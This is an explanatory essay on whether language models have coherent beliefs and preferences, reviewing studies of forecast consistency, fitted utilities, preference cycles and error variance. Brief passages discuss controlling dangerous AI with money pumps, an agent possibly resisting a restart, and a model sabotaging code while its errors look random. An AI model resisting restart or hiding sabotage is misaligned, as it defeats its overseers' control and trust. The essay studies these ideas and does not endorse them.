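Goldstein compares a model that stays consistent with its earlier answers to a resolute chooser. He leaves open whether those earlier answers give the model coherent preferences or merely override preferences that remain incoherent.

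### Beliefs without desires

Goldstein also thinks his results make it doubtful that language models have beliefs and desires at all. According to interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. The strictest version of this view requires the system's behaviour to satisfy the axioms of decision theory, so a single cycle of preferences would disqualify it.

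That would probably disqualify people too, so Goldstein considers a looser version. If an organism maximised expected utility 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random, the best explanation of its behaviour would still mention what it believes and wants. The same goes for people, whose lapses psychologists explain by particular biases. But he thinks a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying that it follows its token probabilities.

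This explanation doesn't obviously compete with one that mentions beliefs and desires. A person's hand moves because of signals in her nerves, but it can also be true that she reached for the cup because she wanted coffee. We also have to explain why the token probabilities are what they are. A pure text predictor's probabilities are explained by the text it learned from, but if a system keeps rewriting a program until its tests pass, the best explanation might well mention a goal. Goldstein allows that a model might count as having beliefs and desires if it were coherent about as often as people are.

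One could look for beliefs inside the model instead of in its outputs. Goldstein imagines that you are trapped inside a language model and can control only its token probabilities. You might at best make the first letters of the bets it accepts spell "help". He thinks the model's bets would be incoherent even if you were a perfectly coherent agent.

But it is hard to see why you would be stuck with incoherent bets. To bet coherently under greedy selection, you would only need to make "21 dollars" the most likely answer about A, "25 dollars" the most likely about B, and "46 dollars" the most likely about "A or B". If the model sampled, you could give each of those answers a probability close to 1. You would be stuck only if something forced you to spread the probabilities in the wrong way, which is the second assumption again.

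Goldstein has a separate objection to Hofweber and colleagues, who measure a model's credence by how much of its probability goes to assent. A belief, he says, is a state that combines with a desire to cause action. Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella because she also wants to stay dry. When a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and then outputs "yes", it does so because the word is probable, and no desire is involved.

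We also can't treat the token probabilities as measuring how much the model values its options, because probability and value combine differently. If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.4, "A or B" has a probability of 0.7. But if A is worth 3 and B is worth 4, "A or B" is worth between 3 and 4.

This is a good objection to finding beliefs in a model trained only to predict text, and Hofweber and colleagues agree that such a model has none. It is less clear that a belief must always work together with a desire. A state might count as a belief if it could guide action once the system had a goal. Suppose the hospital connects the model to the courier robot's planner, whose goal is to get the samples delivered early. The planner then combines that goal with the model's probability of 0.7 for "the lift is working" and sends the robot to the lift. In other work, Goldstein and Levinstein answer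 several sceptical arguments against attributing beliefs and desires to language models, focusing more on internal representations than on dispositions to act.

### Training for results instead of text

A language model's architecture allows it to give one answer a probability very close to 1, though Goldstein calls the incoherence architectural. He expects the model to spread its probability because it has to predict varied text. Developers now train most models further with other objectives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two of these, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. In a footnote, Goldstein says that fine-tuning with human feedback is irrelevant to his argument.

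It looks relevant to his second assumption. Suppose developers reward the model's stated forecasts by the Brier score, and propositions like A turn out to be true 21% of the time. The average penalty is 0.174 if the model always says 30%, about 0.173 if it samples from its three answers, and about 0.166 if it always says 21%. This training therefore favours giving the average every time, as the coherent person did. The differences are small, so this effect might take a long time to appear. Andrews reports that in one experiment, reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced the profit available from a model's inconsistencies, even though the training didn't target consistency.

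Other rewards would concentrate the model's probability without making the model coherent. A reward of one point for each correct yes-or-no answer favours always giving the more likely answer, so the model would always deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B", as the greedy model did. Preference tuning could even teach the model to choose in a cycle. If five raters had the same rankings as the five voters, and the reward went to whichever of two actions most raters preferred, a model that earned as much reward as possible would pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

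So reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee coherence, but it removes Goldstein's reason for thinking that coherence is impossible. Developers often limit how far a model moves from the original text predictor during this training, which preserves some of the spread. But a greedy model can still be coherent as long as the right answers are the most likely ones.

Results from GPT-OSS-120B suggest that real incoherence often has a different source. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times in separate sessions, it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, yet its answers to different questions still didn't fit together. In Goldstein's terms, that looks more like a failure of semantic coherence. His argument shows that a model could be incoherent even without such failures, but they may account for most of the incoherence we see.

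### Reasoning, averaging and arithmetic

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The model in Goldstein's example could list its three hypotheses, multiply each by its weight, and report 21%, which is the only sensible continuation once the calculation is written down. But some uncertainty remains, because the model might list different hypotheses in another session. It will be coherent across sessions only if it reasons in much the same way each time.

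The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more coherent. According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but comply much better when they reason more. He also cites a study by Daniel Paleka and co-authors in which forecasts remained substantially inconsistent even with extended reasoning.

A simpler remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and average its answers. If Goldstein's assumptions hold and the model samples its answers, the averages will approach 21%, 25% and 46%, so a short program that does this can make the forecasts as close to coherent as we like. Averaging helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, since its answers hardly varied.

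Averaging rankings is less useful. Actions A, B and C all score exactly 1 if we give two points for a first place and one for a second, and weight the points by Goldstein's figures. The rankings show which action is better but not by how much, so a system that has to choose among the actions needs a number for how good each outcome is.

An agent can ask its language model for probabilities and values and have a program do the arithmetic. Suppose the courier robot's language model gives probabilities of 0.66 that the lift is working and 0.44 that it isn't. The program divides both by their sum, 1.1, to get 0.6 and 0.4. The model also supplies values for arriving early, on time and late, and the program compares the lift with the ramp by expected utility, as in the robot's original choice between them. If the program saves these numbers and uses them in every session, the robot's choices can't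 form a cycle, because each option has a single expected utility.

The system could still be badly wrong about the lift, and it is only as coherent as the list of outcomes it works with. The model might describe the same decision in two ways and get different results from the program. But this problem comes from the inputs, and predicting text doesn't make it inevitable.

Goldstein could say that the agent here is the whole system and that the language model is only a part of it. He describes a similar design, in which a model has a utility function as well as token probabilities and chooses its output by expected value, and he contrasts it with how language models work. This reply would defend the claim in his title, but not his further claim that next-word prediction may keep advanced AI systems from maximising expected utility, because developers can build those systems out of more than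 a next-word predictor.

The same difficulty affects his proposal for controlling dangerous AI. He suggests that if language models ever held a lot of resources and turned against us, we could use money pumps to take them away. It wouldn't matter if the models knew they were exploitable, because they would still output the most likely answer. He adds that it may be safer to keep conversations short, since a long one gives an agent time to develop stable preferences. Such an agent might also resist a restart, because the next conversation could produce an agent with different goals.

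A money pump could work on a system that handles each offer in a new session and keeps no record of its trades. But an AI system that had acquired and held large resources would almost certainly keep accounts, so the text it was continuing would include a record that it had just paid to swap B for A.

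## Measured consistency of language models' forecasts and preferences

Goldstein used invented numbers, which don't show how incoherent real models are. Researchers have studied this by asking a model many related questions and comparing its answers. They can also check a model's forecasts against what later happens.

### Turning an inconsistency into a sure profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked a model groups of logically related questions about the future, one question at a time, and checked the answers against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the forecasts for an event and its negation must sum to 1. Another is that the forecast for P, multiplied by the forecast for Q if P happens, must equal the forecast for "P and Q".

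One way to put violations of different rules on one scale is to imagine a trader who bets against the model, with the model's forecasts as the starting prices. If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat the same bets and win any amount, so the profit wouldn't measure the size of the inconsistency. Each price therefore moves as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a question from a to b earns log b − log a if the event happens, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't. The inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

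Take the model with credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. The trader does best by moving these prices to about 0.604 and 0.396:

| | Profit on p | Profit on not-p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p is true | −0.147 | 0.190 | 0.043 |
| If p is false | 0.277 | −0.234 | 0.043 |

For forecasts of x for an event and y for its negation, the sure profit is

−2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

which is zero only when x and y sum to 1.

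This is the accuracy argument with the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score. The trader's profit equals the improvement in score from the old pair of forecasts to the new pair, whatever the outcome. The nearest coherent pair by the Brier score, 0.6 and 0.4, was almost the same.

Because the measure uses a logarithm, it penalizes the same error more when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Two forecasts that should sum to 1 are off by 0.1 whether they are 0.5 and 0.6 or 0.89 and 0.01, but the sure profit is about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.06 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which allows for a little noise.

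### Consistent forecasts and accurate ones

They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The questions were about events settled in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles.

The models were often inconsistent. On the questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check 58% of the time and the check with two paraphrases of the same question 56% of the time. It failed 27% of the checks of the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

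Because the events had already happened, Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. These are some of the correlations for the trader's profit, where a positive number means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q if P, and "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
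| "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but some checks were nearly useless for predicting accuracy. Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly weaker than the result for all ten checks. The number of forecasters was also small.

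To test whether removing inconsistency improves forecasts, the team replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's coherent prices. The new forecasts were more consistent with the rule used to correct them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

This is compatible with the guarantee that the coherent pair scores better, because the guarantee is about the total score for both questions. In the example, if p is true, the forecast for p gets worse, falling from 0.7 to 0.604, and all of the gain comes from the forecast for not-p. A benchmark that scores only the original question can miss the gain. A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. As Paleka and colleagues point out, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

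These results are two years old. Newer models may do better, although the later GPT-OSS-120B also gave incoherent forecasts when it answered related questions in separate sessions. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further consistency checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, so researchers will be able to compare consistency with accuracy again.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

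Because no later event can show that a model was right to prefer one outcome to another, researchers can only check whether its preferences are consistent with each other, whether they stay the same when the question changes in irrelevant ways, and whether the model acts on them.

In the best-known study of fit, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the outcomes to measure how often a model chose one over the other.

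They summarised these rates with a random-utility model. It treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², and says that the outcome with the higher draw gets chosen. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a number. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

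The larger models' choices fitted this description better. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Models with higher MMLU scores also assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The team concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

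All of the models came out before 2025, but the results are still evidence that a text predictor's choices need not be chaotic, at least when we average over many answers. They are much weaker evidence that the models have complete preferences.

### What forced choices hide

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have gaps in its preferences. As a proxy for completeness, they measured how decisively models chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. But an agent with a gap must also choose "A" or "B" if those are the only answers allowed.

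Suppose the courier robot has a gap between the lift and the ramp, which remains when the lift costs 1 credit, and it picks at random whenever it has no preference. Its choices will then look like this:

| Choice | Robot's choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Free lift over costly lift | 100% | almost 100% |
| Ramp over free lift | 50% | 48% |
| Ramp over costly lift | 50% | 52% |

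The predictions come from giving the free lift, the ramp and the costly lift mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the two lifts and 10 for the ramp. The fit is nearly perfect, but the model represents the gap in the robot's preferences as a very noisy utility for the ramp. If the robot instead filled every gap by taking the faster route, its choices would form a complete ranking with no noise.

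Adding options can worsen the fit. If we add a ramp that costs 1 credit, the robot will always choose the free ramp over it, and the free ramp's large variance makes that consistent choice hard to reproduce. But ordinary inconsistency could equally cause a poor fit, so a poor fit wouldn't identify a gap either.

The same problem affects one of Mazeika and colleagues' examples. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. They support this by showing that utilities fit many models' choices better if such answers count as a 50–50 split.

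That is good evidence that GPT-4o lacked a firm preference, but it might have had a gap instead of a tie. Offering $3,100 would help tell these apart, since an extra $100 should break a tie. The experiments on shutdown times came closer to testing this.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues also used their fitted utilities to calculate how GPT-4o traded off lives in different countries. They estimated that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using either a five-point scale with a neutral option or a four-point scale without one. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on the five-point scale, but again favoured some countries over others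 on the four-point scale.

The neutral answer may just be what developers have trained the model to say. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny having such preferences if asked directly, even though its choices follow a pattern. Khan and colleagues think the pattern is largely a product of the question format. Both could be partly right. A tendency that appears only when the model has to choose might still matter if the model is dividing up a limited aid budget, where it can't answer "No preference". But it would be misleading to call it a settled view about what a life is worth.

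Khan and colleagues also gave five models from 2024 a set of 180 survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of an answer in words, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. The models' ratings changed when they had to give reasons first, and when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

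By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were very similar across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels. The two studies used different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues also compared average utilities, which can be stable even if individual answers change a lot. All their variations kept the forced choice between two options, the feature that mattered most in the comparison of countries.

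*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) still reports large inconsistencies, which depend on how the question is worded and which model answers it. It adds that people's stated preferences also change with framing, so anyone who wants to replace human respondents with a model should check whether the model is less consistent than people are.

### Inconsistency that isn't just noise

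A random-utility model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues, whose mixtures of rankings resembled Goldstein's mechanism, first tested whether such noise could explain all of the inconsistency. Suppose a language model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time. If every option's utility is equally noisy, it must choose X over Z at least 70% of the time. The seven open-weight models they tested, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every task, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

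Some of the violations were cycles. In one task, the models had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Only some of these results conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' model. It lets some utilities be noisier than others, so it can break the 70% rule without any cycle. But it can't reproduce the cycle, because it always predicts that the option with the higher mean utility will win more than half the time.

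The models also broke the rule when they compared the populations of American cities, so this kind of inconsistency isn't specific to values. If a model's answers about three cities form a cycle, we can use the census to find which of them are false, but we have no similar way to find which of its choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman it should give up.

A model can also score highly for transitivity and still behave inconsistently much of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which reported scores close to 1, judges a model by which option it is more likely to choose. In its test of dominance, a model can sometimes pick an investment with a lower return and higher risk without breaking the axiom, provided that it picks the better investment more often. This is a sensible way to look for an underlying ranking, but a customer who gets only one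 answer may be given the worse investment.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that states a preference for an item, such as a kayak, doesn't receive it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had models choose between two tasks and then work on the one they chose. They tested 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, most of which were taken from Quora. In another, each made 720 choices between professional tasks.

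More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate for the Quora questions. Several models, though, strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. The order was random, so a model that always took the first option was in effect choosing at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles.

When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25. So some of the trend seems to come from weaker models choosing options by their position.

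Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because they think cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would average over both orders of the options and interpret the same behaviour as indifference. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as incoherent in Wang and colleagues' study but coherent in Mazeika and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' approach seems better for someone worried about exploitation, since a dealer could choose which option to put first.

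Some of the preferences were strong. Nearly every model's favorite questions were the ones the team had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can choose any topic. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Choices in this experiment have more consequences for the model than answers to a question about kayaks, because the model has to do the task. But it is hard to know whether doing a dull task is at all bad for a model.

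Other studies, surveyed by Wang and colleagues, have compared what models say with what they do. The survey cites a 2025 paper by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions, and a 2026 paper by Huang and co-authors that found that different models state almost the same values but often don't act on them. The fund-managing models likewise stated the right goal but kept the wrong shares.

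Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by offering them outcomes they preferred, but this had no reliable effect. If a model wanted an outcome in the way that people want things, we would expect the prospect of getting it to affect the model's work. The result doesn't prove that models don't want these outcomes, because a model might already have been doing its best or might not have believed the offer. But it suggests that a utility function fitted to a model's choices may not predict what the model will work for.

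None of the cycle counts above involved paid trades, so they don't measure how much a dealer could take from these models.

### Systematic and random failures

An agent could also be inconsistent in how it pursues a goal, doing well on one attempt and failing on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

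Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results vary around that average. The measure of interest is variance as a share of total error.

Suppose three robots try to stop at the laboratory door, each making many attempts:

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 metres past the door | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
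| 3 metres past or 1 metre short, equally often | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 1 metre past or 1 metre short, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first robot behaves as if it had the wrong destination, while the third has the right destination but poor control. The third robot makes the smallest errors, but a larger share of its error is random than for any other robot.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The random share of the models' error rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. For example, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

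Harder questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this trend. To check, the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a clearly higher random share, even though they were about as accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model whose reasoning has become confused may also take longer to finish. When the team gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

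The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower random share of error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The same happened in small models trained from scratch to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a function, where larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

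Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tests can't establish this. The tasks had clear targets, and the team believes the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

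Their measure also differs from coherence as the axioms define it. A model that always gives a credence of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation has no variance, but its credences are incoherent. An agent may also be coherent and still have high variance, if it chooses randomly between options it has no preference between. Variance in results can also hide a stable goal. A model with the goal of sabotaging a program could break a different part of it on each attempt, and much of its error would then count as random.

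Averaging a model's answers reduces the random part of its error. When researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is practical for forecasts but much harder for an agent that acts in the world, since it often can't undo its first attempt.
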